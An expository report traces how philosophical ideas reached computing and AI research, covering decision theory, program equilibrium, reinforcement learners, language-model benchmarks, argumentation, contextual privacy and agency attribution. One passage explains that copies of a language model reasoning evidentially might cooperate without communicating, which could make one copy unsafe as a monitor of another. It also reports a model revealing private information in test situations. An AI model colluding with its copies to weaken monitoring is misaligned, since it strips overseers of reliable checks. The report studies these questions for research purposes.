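In the standard counterexample to evidential theory, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so half of smokers get cancer and only 5% of non-smokers do. Someone values smoking at 10 and cancer at −1,000. By the evidential formula, smoking is worth $10 - 500 = -490$ and abstaining is worth −50, so she should abstain, even though abstaining wouldn't protect her from cancer.

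Evidential theorists answer with the "tickle defence". The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and she can notice it before she decides. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke get cancer no more often than those who don't, so the formula favours smoking. The defence works if she can detect whatever the lesion does to her, which seems a reasonable assumption for a craving but isn't guaranteed.

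In Andy Egan's 2007 counterexample to causal decision theory, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would rather stay alive. He is 99% sure that he isn't a psychopath, and almost certain that only a psychopath would press the button. If he values a world without psychopaths at 100, his own death at −1,000 and doing nothing at 0, then pressing has a causal expected utility of $0.99 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 89$. The theory therefore apparently implies that he should press, even though pressing would convince him that he was about to die.

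Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that such cases add nothing to whatever argument Newcomb's problem already provides against causal theory. Schwarz denies that the theory favours pressing the button. As Paul leans towards pressing, he should think it more likely that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing look worse. With these numbers, he ends up undecided when that probability is 1/11, because pressing and not pressing are then worth the same. Solomon suggests in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that the intuition against pressing may come partly from an ordinary dislike of risk. Of the three, Schwarz's answer is the most convincing as a reading of the theory, though a programmer would still have to specify what an undecided agent does next.

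### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, wanted a theory that takes one box and also smokes. They proposed that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If $f$ is the function and $x$ describes the agent's situation, the agent picks the $a$ that maximises

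$$\sum_s P(s \mid do(f(x) = a))\,u(a,s)$$

To predict the player's choice, the predictor must in effect have computed $f(x)$, the output of the player's algorithm. The Alignment Forum's article *Newcomb's Problem* describes this as a causal model with an extra variable for that output, which affects both the prediction and the choice. If the variable is set to "one box", the predictor fills the opaque box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't depend on $f(x)$, so the agent smokes.

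Yudkowsky and Soares also claim an advantage over both older theories in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at reading faces will take him to town only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once he is in town, paying would neither cause his rescue nor give him new evidence of it, so a follower of either older theory would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. A follower of functional decision theory would pay, so she takes him to town.

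It is unclear what $do$ means when applied to $f(x)$. Intervening on a thermostat makes sense because somebody could turn the dial, but the value of $f(x)$ is a mathematical fact. If $f(x)$ is "one box", then supposing that it is "two boxes" is like supposing that 7 is even, and there is no agreed account of what else would then be true. The ordinary logical "if" doesn't help, since an "if" statement in this sense is true whenever its first part is false. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses an agent that has to choose between $5 and $10. If the agent never takes the $10, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in this sense, and an agent that reasons from provable statements about itself can end up taking the $5 because of that statement.

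It is also unclear which other things compute the same function. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its "logical control", but most predictors aren't copies. In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill imagined two calculators that are identical except that one puts a minus sign exactly where the other doesn't. Whether they run the same algorithm seems to depend on what their users take the sign to mean, and it would be odd for the right choice to depend on that.

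Topper (2020) made functional decision theory more concrete in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* by simulating competition between agents that follow it and agents that follow its rivals, and reported that it did well. In a simulation, however, the programmer can stipulate which agents share a function.

### Programs that read each other

The same issue arises in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if the players are psychological twins, each one's choice is strong evidence of the other's. Lewis argued in 1979 that such players face Newcomb's problem.

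The Israeli computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a version in 2004 that needs no new theory of choice. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. In the simplest example, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each player gets 2 points, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1. Economists had explored similar ideas in the 1980s.

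Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, because if one player adds a harmless comment to her code, the two programs no longer match and both defect.

Mihaly Barasz, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues removed that weakness in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, in a formal system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a system can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$", it can prove $P$. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task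 Solving* (2025) sets out the argument.

1. Let $P$ be "FairBot cooperates with its copy", and let $\Box P$ mean that there is a proof of $P$.
2. If there is a proof of $P$, FairBot will find it and cooperate. The system can verify this from FairBot's code, so it proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves $P$.
4. Both FairBots find that proof, and both cooperate.

The proof of the theorem shows why step 3 is valid, even though it seems to give something for nothing. Gödel's method lets us construct a sentence $L$ that amounts to "if there is a proof of $L$, then $P$". Suppose there is a proof of $L$. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that there is one, and combining this with $L$ gives a proof of $P$. Step 2 then gives $P$ itself. We have now shown that if there is a proof of $L$, then $P$. This is what $L$ states, so we have proved $L$, and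 $P$ follows because $L$ has a proof.

FairBot can't be exploited if its formal system is sound, because then there is no proof that a defector cooperates. It also cooperates with a FairBot written in completely different code. Its flaw is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 3 points. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which defects in that case and still cooperates with FairBot.

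The original FairBot may search for a proof forever, so Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which lets programs with finite but sufficient computing time cooperate too. Another program, which doesn't use proofs, cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs simulate each other to a depth of about 20 on average before one cooperates outright, and every level above copies that move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and the proof-based kind also cooperate with each other.

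MIRI's 2013 essay overstated the connection when it described this work as mostly turning Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality" into mathematics. Hofstadter thought that two rational people in the same position should cooperate because they would both reach the same conclusion, without needing to read each other's minds. FairBot, however, needs the other program's code, and its procedure doesn't take into account what its own choice is evidence for.

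### What reinforcement learners do

A value-based reinforcement learner estimates how much reward each action brings and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what such learners do when the outcome depends on their policy as well as on the action they take. One example is a self-driving car. If it drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are, and the car learns that careful driving is rewarded. But once people know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it.

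In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque one 10 if full. The predictor knows the learner's policy and fills the opaque box with probability $p$, the same probability with which the learner takes one box. Taking one box then earns $10p$ on average and taking both earns $10p + 5$. The policy as a whole earns

$$p \times 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p$$

The best policy is therefore always to take one box, which earns 10. But at every value of $p$, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner moves towards always taking both, which earns 5.

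Bell and colleagues proved that such learners can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Philosophers had proposed ratifiability as a standard of rationality, and Bell and colleagues used it to predict what software does. Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a man is trying to avoid Death, who has predicted which of two cities he will be in. The best policy is to choose at random, but a learner that nearly always takes its currently favoured action can't keep to that policy. In simulations of an uneven version, with at least 20,000 runs per setting, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough did reliably find the best probabilities for choosing each city.

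A reinforcement learner's behaviour depends on which correlations it meets in training, so it is not a causal decision theorist by nature. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The learner then learns to take only one box, because that pays more. In response to an argument that training favours causal decision theory, a reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog similarly points out that twins learn to cooperate if their random choices are synchronised so that they always act alike.

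*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that causal and evidential decision theory both misdescribe the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. It studies learners that consider a set of hypotheses about their environment and prepare for the worst case.

### What language models answer

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions for language models on Newcomb-like problems. Some test capability, for example by asking what causal theory recommends in a given case, and others test attitude by asking what the model itself would do. More capable models gave more evidential answers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 407 capability questions, on which guessing scores 40%, and 130 attitude questions. *Introducing the Conceptual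 Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the capability questions right.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 confirms the correlation between capability and evidential answers, and adds that both increase when a model spends longer thinking. Anthropic runs the test because copies of a model that reason evidentially might cooperate without communicating. That could make it unsafe to use one copy to monitor another, but it could also make such models easier to cooperate with.

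The test can't show that the models follow evidential theory in particular, because evidential and functional theory almost always agree on these questions, as the dataset's creators explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model. Yudkowsky suspected that the models were following functional theory, and Mythos 5 at maximum effort mentions functional theory in most transcripts. But Opus 4.7 departed from the evidential answer on 17 of the questions the creators analysed, and the two theories agree on 13 of those, so most of the departures don't support Yudkowsky's suspicion.

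A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 responses from 15 models on 64 problems and found 84% support for evidential theory. The models correctly answered 93.8% of questions about evidential theory but only 48.7% about causal theory, so some of that support may just reflect their difficulty with causal theory.

An informal test in early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, shows how little a one-box answer reveals about the reasoning behind it. All seven models took one box. When the $1 million prize was cut to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. The post treats switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle, but evidential decision theory recommends switching unless the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. At 99% accuracy, taking one box has an expected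 value of about $991, and taking both about $1,010. Grok calculated roughly these figures and still took one box.

Training can also change a model's answers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The training compared 16 attempts at each problem, scored each by how it would do against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a defector facing a cooperator gains 2 points while the cooperator loses 1. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, the defectors average about 1.07 points and the cooperators about −0.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though every attempt would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

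Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and two moved the other way. The experimenters chose a set-up that would produce the effect easily, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Still, training on a narrow game changed what the model said about decision theory in the abstract, which suggests that developers could shift these attitudes without meaning to.

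### Why so few people use these theories

On this report's scale, evidential theory, causal theory and proof-based cooperation are formal theories without users, apart from the researchers who use them to study learners and language models. Any programmer can implement the formulas of the two older theories, so missing mathematics can't explain their lack of users. Disagreement isn't much of an obstacle either, since engineers adopted tense logic without settling what "will" means, and someone who only wants the most reward can ask which policy earns more.

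Rarity explains more, but only in the sense that designers rarely have to choose between the theories. Situations in which others respond to a predictable policy are common, as the self-driving car shows. A designer chooses the policy before anyone predicts it, and at that stage a causal theorist would also build a machine that takes one box. Game theory already models a leader who commits to a policy and followers who respond. The choice of theory matters to the designer only when the prediction was made before she started, or when the machine itself has to reconsider its policy halfway through. Copies of the same language model that meet while working for different users may make such cases more common.

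Program equilibrium also has all the mathematics it needs, but it lacks a setting where programs can read each other's code and be sure that this is the code that will run. Companies usually keep their code secret, and nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do.

Functional decision theory still has no general definition of its central relation, the dependence of other things on an algorithm's output. In Newcomb's problem, the user can draw the arrow from the algorithm to the prediction by hand. If the predictor relies on psychology, or an opponent runs a slightly different model, she has to guess how much depends on her algorithm's output, and the theory gives her no way to check the guess.

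## What separated the ideas that transferred from those that did not

Functional decision theory offers no way to check its central guess, and Solomonoff's prior would need a computer that can't exist. Reasons like these are easy to find for any single case, but they explain something only if they also hold in the other cases. The six common explanations below are therefore stated as claims that a case could refute.

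- Exactness: an idea transfers once someone gives it an exact formal statement.
- Outside demand: an idea transfers only if people outside philosophy are already working on the problem it solves.
- Affordable computation: an idea transfers only if it has a tractable version.
- No reductive definition: an idea transfers only after its developers stop trying to define the concept in clearer terms.
- Agreed test: an idea transfers only if its users can tell whether it worked without settling the philosophical question.
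- People in both fields: an idea transfers only if someone who has worked in both fields carries it across.

Ten cases can't show how common any of these factors is, especially since they weren't picked at random. Even if only 60% of all transfers involved a certain factor, there would be about an 8% chance that five transfers picked at random all involved it. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every transfer.

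| Idea | Exact statement first | Outside demand | Affordable | No reductive definition | Agreed test | People in both fields | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | deployed tool |
| Tense logic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | deployed tool |
| Bratman's theory of intention | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | deployed tool |
| Causal graphs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | deployed tool |
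| Logic of knowledge | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | no | working theory |
| Carnap's inductive logic | yes | yes | yes | no | no | partly | formal theory |
| Solomonoff's prior | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | formal theory |
| AGM belief revision | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | yes | formal theory |
| Standard deontic logic | yes | partly | yes | yes | no | yes | formal theory |
| Causal and evidential decision theory | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | formal theory |

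Each entry simplifies a long history, and several could reasonably be judged the other way. Carnap is especially hard to judge because people did come to use his formula, but they learned it from statisticians who hadn't got it from him.

### Three explanations that fail

Standard deontic logic had exact axioms and a precise semantics, but it found few users. Computational difficulty can't explain this, because deciding whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete both in this logic and in linear temporal logic, which engineers use all the time. So exactness isn't enough for an idea to transfer. It doesn't have to come first either, since software agents were already running on stacks of plans while the logics of intention developed separately. A program is also exact, but the fact that someone has to write one explains little about why an idea transfers.

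Ideas have transferred both with and without reductive definitions. Glymour makes the best case for giving up such definitions. In *Bayes arrows*, he pointed out that Euclid's geometry doesn't use a definition of "point", and asked his readers to imagine a history of geometry spent trying to find one. Causal graphs fit his view well. But Ramsey defined degrees of belief by choices between gambles, and Halpern and Moses defined a processor's knowledge by which runs it cannot distinguish. Both definitions are reductive, and both ideas transferred. Glymour also counts Ramsey as a success, because he gave axioms, but Ramsey evidently gave both axioms and a reductive definition. Standard deontic logic treats obligation as basic and gained nothing from doing so.

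Ramsey, Halpern and Moses did not require their definitions to match everything people mean by "believe" or "know". Like the causal graphs, their definitions fit Carnap's preference for fruitfulness over similarity to the original concept. When a definition has to match people's judgments, as with the cause of a particular event, new counterexamples keep appearing.

Pnueli got tense logic from a textbook, so an idea can transfer without people who work in both fields. Having such people isn't sufficient either, since Jones and Sergot brought philosophy and computing together on deontic logic but gained few users. Such people probably do help when there is no textbook yet. The Reasoner (2019), a philosophy gazette, notes that philosophers at Carnegie Mellon have long worked with economists, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists. Glymour attributes the few successes to the philosophers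 involved being well prepared and having jobs or money that let them ignore disciplinary boundaries.

### Three that survive, with some damage

Outside demand, feasible computation and an agreed test better distinguish the ideas that transferred from those that did not. All five ideas that transferred have all three at least in part, and each of the other five clearly lacks at least one.

Decision analysis is a counterexample to the agreed test, though. A forecaster's probabilities can be scored against the weather, but people hire decision analysts even though they can't tell afterwards whether they decided well, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly and clients never see how the alternative would have gone. Weakening the test to require only that users can check whether someone followed the procedure correctly doesn't help, because proofs in standard deontic logic pass that check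 too. So the test is false as a strict rule and holds only as a tendency.

Tests may matter more in determining which methods last. The 1989 logic of authentication lost ground to tools that found attacks it had missed, and everyone agreed that a successful attack counts as a failure.

The three factors sort the table well, but this is weak evidence that they explain the outcomes. Six columns can be combined in 63 ways, so it is unsurprising that some combination separates ten cases. Feasibility and an agreed test would separate them without outside demand. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each case turned out, and this is most likely to bias the entries for outside demand, because a problem looks urgent once someone has solved it. A safer rule is to count a problem only if outsiders had spent effort or money on it before they encountered the philosophy. Pnueli's case meets that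 standard because people had already been trying to prove programs correct for years.

### Speech acts

New cases are a fairer test. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin argued in the 1950s that people use sentences to do things, such as promise, warn or order, and the American philosopher John Searle turned this into a systematic theory in 1969. In the early 1990s, researchers funded by the US military developed KQML, a language for exchanging knowledge between programs from different makers. It labelled each message with the act it performed, such as telling or asking. The industry body FIPA then produced a more exact standard, with definitions based partly on Cohen and Levesque's work on intention.

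Under FIPA's definition, an agent that informs another of $p$ believes $p$, intends the other to believe it, and doesn't already think the other has an opinion on whether $p$ is true. There was outside demand, and labelling messages takes almost no work. But no one can inspect the beliefs of another company's program, so no one can test whether a message meets the definition. Given the three factors, we would expect people to use the labels and ignore the definitions.

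Programmers built systems with the message format, mostly in research, but rarely enforced the conditions on agents' mental states. In 1998, Singh objected that an observer could not test whether agents met those conditions. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create, which an observer can check against a record of what the agents later did. Two recent protocols for language-model agents, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, specify message formats and tasks but not beliefs.

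### Arguments that defeat arguments

The philosopher John Pollock wanted to know how perception can justify beliefs even though it is sometimes wrong. If a wall looks red, you have a reason to think it is red. Someone could rebut that reason with evidence that the wall is white, or undercut it by pointing out that a red lamp is shining on the wall. The lamp removes your reason to think the wall is red, without being evidence that it is another color. Pollock built this distinction into a program called OSCAR.

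In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung reduced the subject to a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. His most cautious rule is easy to carry out:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject everything that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Ignore the rejected arguments and repeat until nothing changes.

In the wall example, no argument attacks the lamp argument, so the program accepts it and rejects the argument from appearance. If someone then shows that the lamp was off, the program accepts this new argument, rejects the lamp argument, and accepts the argument from appearance again. Applying the rule takes only polynomial time. Dung also showed that several earlier systems, including one of Pollock's, are special cases of his framework.

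Dung's theory of argumentation met a demand, because artificial intelligence researchers had been struggling with rules that have exceptions, and its cautious rule for accepting arguments takes little computation. It is harder to test which of his rules gives the right answer. Suppose a suspect's fingerprints are on a safe that arrived in July, and his lawyer assumes that he still worked there then. His boss testifies that he had left in May, but the payroll records say June. The cautious rule accepts neither date, so it can't reject the lawyer's assumption. Another of Dung's rules considers each date in turn and rejects the assumption because it fails on both. That seems right if one of the two sources must be reliable, but perhaps neither is.

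Without an agreed test, we would expect much formal research and few outside users, and this is mostly what exists. Researchers hold competitions for programs that solve Dung's problems. But AnneMarie Borg and Floris Bex reported in 2020 that the Dutch police were using several applications based on this work. One helps people report online trade fraud, and stops asking questions when no further answer could change its conclusion. The law and police specialists specify what counts as fraud, which supplies the missing test. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the outcome was known.

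### Privacy and context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2004 that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Her account, which she calls contextual integrity, treats privacy as neither secrecy nor control. For example, a patient wants her doctor to tell a specialist about her heart condition, but not to tell her employer. Describing a flow means specifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the condition under which it is shared, such as in confidence.

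Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addressed a privacy problem that engineers and regulators already had, and it takes little work to apply. They describe a flow of information by specifying five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the conditions on sharing it. Researchers can also partly test the theory by asking people whether a particular flow is acceptable. In 2018 Noah Apthorpe and colleagues generated 3,840 flows for smart-home devices by varying the five parameters, and had 1,731 American adults rate them. In 2023 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues used the theory to design a test for language models, and found that GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of situations where people would have kept quiet. People's ratings can't establish whether a norm is good, and Nissenbaum herself thinks that some existing norms should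 be replaced.

This is the clearest success of the four, and it further weakens the claim about exactness. In 2006, Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, Nissenbaum and others published an exact version of the theory in temporal logic and used it to express parts of American privacy law. Most people who use the theory rely on the five blanks instead. Datta later helped build a system to check how Microsoft's Bing handled personal data, and the system's policy language consisted of simple rules with exceptions.

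### Rawls and the worst-off group

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society, among other conditions. Some machine learning researchers apply a similar rule to errors. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for 90% of its users and 30% wrong for the rest, an average of 7.5%. A second version gets 9% and 12% wrong for the same groups, an average of 9.3%. Ordinary training would select the first version because its average error is lower, while a rule based only on the worst-off group's error would select the second.

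In 2018 Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues, who cited Rawls, showed why the first version can also get worse over time. If minority users leave in frustration, the next round of training has less data from them, which increases the model's errors on that minority. Their method limits the error for every group above a certain size, even if nobody knows who belongs to which group.

People want fair systems, and the computation is feasible, but there is no agreed test of fairness. In 2016 and 2017 researchers proved that several plausible tests conflict when the predicted outcome is more common in some groups than in others, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. The three factors therefore predict little use of Rawls's principle as a general standard of fairness. Researchers do often train for the worst-off group, but many of them do so to keep a system working when the mix of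 users changes, and the worst group's error rate is an accepted test of that.

It is also doubtful that this method came from Rawls. The statistician Abraham Wald was choosing procedures by their worst-case loss around 1940, and Rawls drew on decision theory when he compared his principle to such rules. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society and for goods such as income and opportunity, which do not include a recogniser's error rate. Machine learning may have taken mostly a justification and a name from him.

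The factors match the outcomes for speech acts and contextual integrity. They don't fully account for argumentation on their own, and whether they fit Rawls depends on what counts as his idea. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because all four cases are well known and their outcomes were already public.

### Independent invention

Whatever made the five methods spread, none of them clearly needed a philosopher in the first place, because people outside philosophy made similar discoveries independently. Robins had the formula for interventions, Lamport had his own version of "eventually", Aumann defined common knowledge, von Neumann had a way to measure utility, and a planning system with stacks was already running when Bratman's book came out.

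An independent invention is strong evidence that the philosophical work wasn't necessary, but the lack of one shows very little, because once an idea is in print people read it instead of inventing it. Leibniz developed calculus independently of Newton, and no one concludes that Newton contributed nothing. Independent inventions show at most that philosophers were as replaceable as other discoverers. Philosophers may still have saved people years, and Bratman's argument for sticking to a plan has no obvious independent counterpart.

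### What citation records add

Counting publications avoids some of the trouble with famous cases. In *Philosophy in Science*, Pradeu, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) looked for philosophers who help to solve scientific problems rather than comment on science. They defined philosophers of science as people, other than professional scientists, who had published at least two papers across 17 specialist journals between 1977 and 2017. Of the 100 most cited, 78 had published in a scientific journal at least once and 29 at least five times.

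They also found 101 philosophers with five or more papers in scientific journals, 71 of whom weren't among the 100 most cited. Papers by this group received just under two-thirds of the citations of an average paper in the same scientific field and year. Papers by philosophers who published less often in scientific journals received between 30% and 40%. Philosophers published more in physics than in any other field but had the least effect there.

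Citations can be perfunctory, so Pradeu and colleagues also read the papers. They picked out 177 that addressed a scientific problem, used philosophical tools and made a scientific proposal. They acknowledge that most of the proposals were concepts or contributions to a debate, and that very few were scientific results. One of those few is David Malament's 1977 theorem that, under certain conditions, the causal structure of space-time fixes most of its geometry. Physicists who work on quantum gravity use the theorem widely.

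Another of their examples is a deployed tool. Biomedical databases used relations such as "is a" and "part of" without consistent definitions, which made the databases risky to combine. In 2005 the philosopher Barry Smith and colleagues supplied definitions that distinguish relations between classes from relations between individual things. The maintainers of a large chemical database then corrected their usage. This fits the three surviving factors well: the curators already had the problem, the definitions took little effort to apply, and chemists can recognise a wrong classification.

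Scientists co-authored 66% of the 177 papers. By comparison, 86% of articles in the same 17 philosophy journals have a single author (Khelfaoui, Gingras and colleagues, *The visibility of philosophy of science in the sciences, 1980-2018*). Some of the gap reflects scientists' habit of writing in teams, but it still suggests that working across fields helps, even if it isn't necessary. The study of the 177 papers has no matching sample of philosophers who tried to contribute and failed, so it can't show which factor made the difference.

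Khelfaoui and colleagues counted every citation to the 17 journals. About half came from philosophy, 28.8% from the social sciences and other humanities, and 21.3% from natural science, medicine, engineering and mathematics. For the rest of philosophy, that last figure was only 5.9%. But of the roughly 170 authors whose articles in these journals were cited mainly in the sciences, only 7% were philosophers of science. Most were scientists who had published in a philosophy journal, such as Lotfi Zadeh, the engineer who invented fuzzy logic. Another 200 authors were cited by both philosophers and scientists, and about 80% of those were philosophers of science.

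Khelfaoui and colleagues call this visibility, not influence. Einstein said that Hume and Mach had influenced him, but he didn't cite their philosophy in his physics papers. A scientist can also cite a philosopher's work without using it.

*Why Science Needs Philosophy* (2019), by the philosopher Lucie Laplane and colleagues, several of them scientists, uses examples from stem cell research, immunology and cognitive science. The stem cell example is the most practical. "Stemness", a cell's ability to renew itself and produce other kinds of cell, could be a fixed property of certain cells, depend on their surroundings, or be something other cells can acquire. If ordinary tumour cells can acquire it, killing a cancer's stem cells won't cure the patient, because others will replace them. *Towards a classification of stem cells* distinguishes four such possibilities to guide the choice of treatment.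 The contribution to immunology is less definite, and *Immunology and individuality* ends with a list of questions for philosophers and immunologists to discuss.

The false-belief test in cognitive science grew out of an informal remark by philosophers, and nobody had to formalise belief to make it usable. In 1978 two psychologists asked whether chimpanzees understand what others think. Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, replied that an animal could predict someone's behaviour from the facts alone, so the experiment needed a person with a false belief. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner ran such a test on children. A boy puts chocolate in one cupboard, his mother moves it while he is out, and the child has to say where the boy will look for it. Psychologists have used versions of the test ever since.

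Advocates chose these cases, which therefore show that such contributions are possible, but not that they are common. *Biology Needs Philosophy, But What Philosophy?* (DiFrisco and Orzack, 2026) argues that philosophers of biology have mostly failed to help biologists. It attributes this failure to biologists who don't know what philosophy offers, philosophers who don't know enough biology, and professional norms that reward philosophers for work biologists have no use for.

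### Glymour's manifesto

In December 2011 Glymour went much further in a brief manifesto. He suggested that a university short of money could do without a philosophy department whose members influenced only one another, but should keep one that won large grants and whose work other subjects used. He also complained that most philosophers refuse to learn mathematics or programming and rely on intuition alone, which he compared to having good legs and "walking on your fingertips".

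Other formal philosophers were among the critics. In the comments on *Formal philosophy is not parochial* (2011), a post on a mathematical philosophy blog, one commenter called Glymour's manifesto bad publicity for formal philosophy and excellent material for a class on fallacies. He argued that there is no sharp line between formal and informal philosophy, and that what matters is whether a tool clarifies the problem. Another worried that Glymour would alienate informal philosophers who might have been sympathetic.

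Grants were an awkward measure even for Glymour's purposes. The Templeton Foundation gave some of the largest philosophy grants at the time to projects on free will and religious belief, which were presumably not what he had in mind. Funders also award grants for proposed work, which is harder to judge than finished work.

A deeper objection is that philosophy shouldn't be judged by its usefulness to other fields at all. Someone who wants to know whether people have free will, or what they owe each other, isn't trying to supply computer scientists with methods, and hasn't failed if computer scientists take no interest. That seems right, so whether an idea transferred doesn't settle whether the work was worth doing.

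Glymour's measure would also be risky for a university that cared only about usefulness, because uses can take decades to appear. Tense logic took about fifty years to get from Prior's work to the chip industry's standard. In 1970, an administrator would have found hardly any engineers using it. Glymour partly conceded this in the manifesto, where he wrote that philosophy departments are useful as shelters for people whose questions scientists can't yet see.

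Glymour's advice about training is easier to defend. He, Spirtes and Scheines could write the programs that tested their ideas about causation, which few philosophers could have done. But he later told Marshall that computer scientists and statisticians had increasingly taken over the study of scientific method by the 1980s, and that a young person with his interests would now do better to study statistics and machine learning. If he is right, future researchers with those interests will probably work outside philosophy departments.

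## Measuring agency and attributing goals to AI systems, since 2018

Most recent research on agency comes from AI companies and computer science departments, where people want to know whether an AI system has goals, what they are, and how hard it pursues them. But much of this research starts from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The intentional stance

From 1971 onwards, Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it works as designed, which is how people know that an alarm clock will ring at seven. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants best. This lets a chess player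 predict that a computer will take her undefended queen, even though she can't calculate the currents inside it.

Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour in many situations, and that nothing more is required. Critics objected that this makes thermostats believers, since one can predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. Dennett accepted the conclusion and called the thermostat the simplest artefact for which this approach works. He excluded a lectern, because describing it as wanting to stay where it is predicts nothing that people didn't already know. He thought the difference between a thermostat and a person was one of degree.

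In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised a harder case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. The intentional stance predicts the machine's replies very well, although the machine only looks them up. If the machine has no beliefs, then whether a system has beliefs depends on what happens inside it as well as on what it does.

As a method, the stance also doesn't specify how good the predictions must be or what to compare them with. Several groups have tried to fill these gaps.

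### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two explanations of a system that takes inputs and gives outputs. On the device explanation, the system follows a table of reactions. On the agent explanation, it mostly takes the best available action towards some goal and sometimes makes mistakes. If both start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

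where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the candidate agents, and $M_d$ is the same average for devices.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The candidate devices, of which there were more than $10^{14}$, reacted only to their last move and whatever was in front of them. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about $e^{-11.3}$ under the agent explanation and about $e^{-18.2}$ under the device explanation, so the odds were roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device.

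An agent doesn't have to be efficient to be identified as one. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favoured an agent by almost 100,000 to 1, because a device with simple reactions would rarely get there at all. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned to another, the odds favoured a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals.

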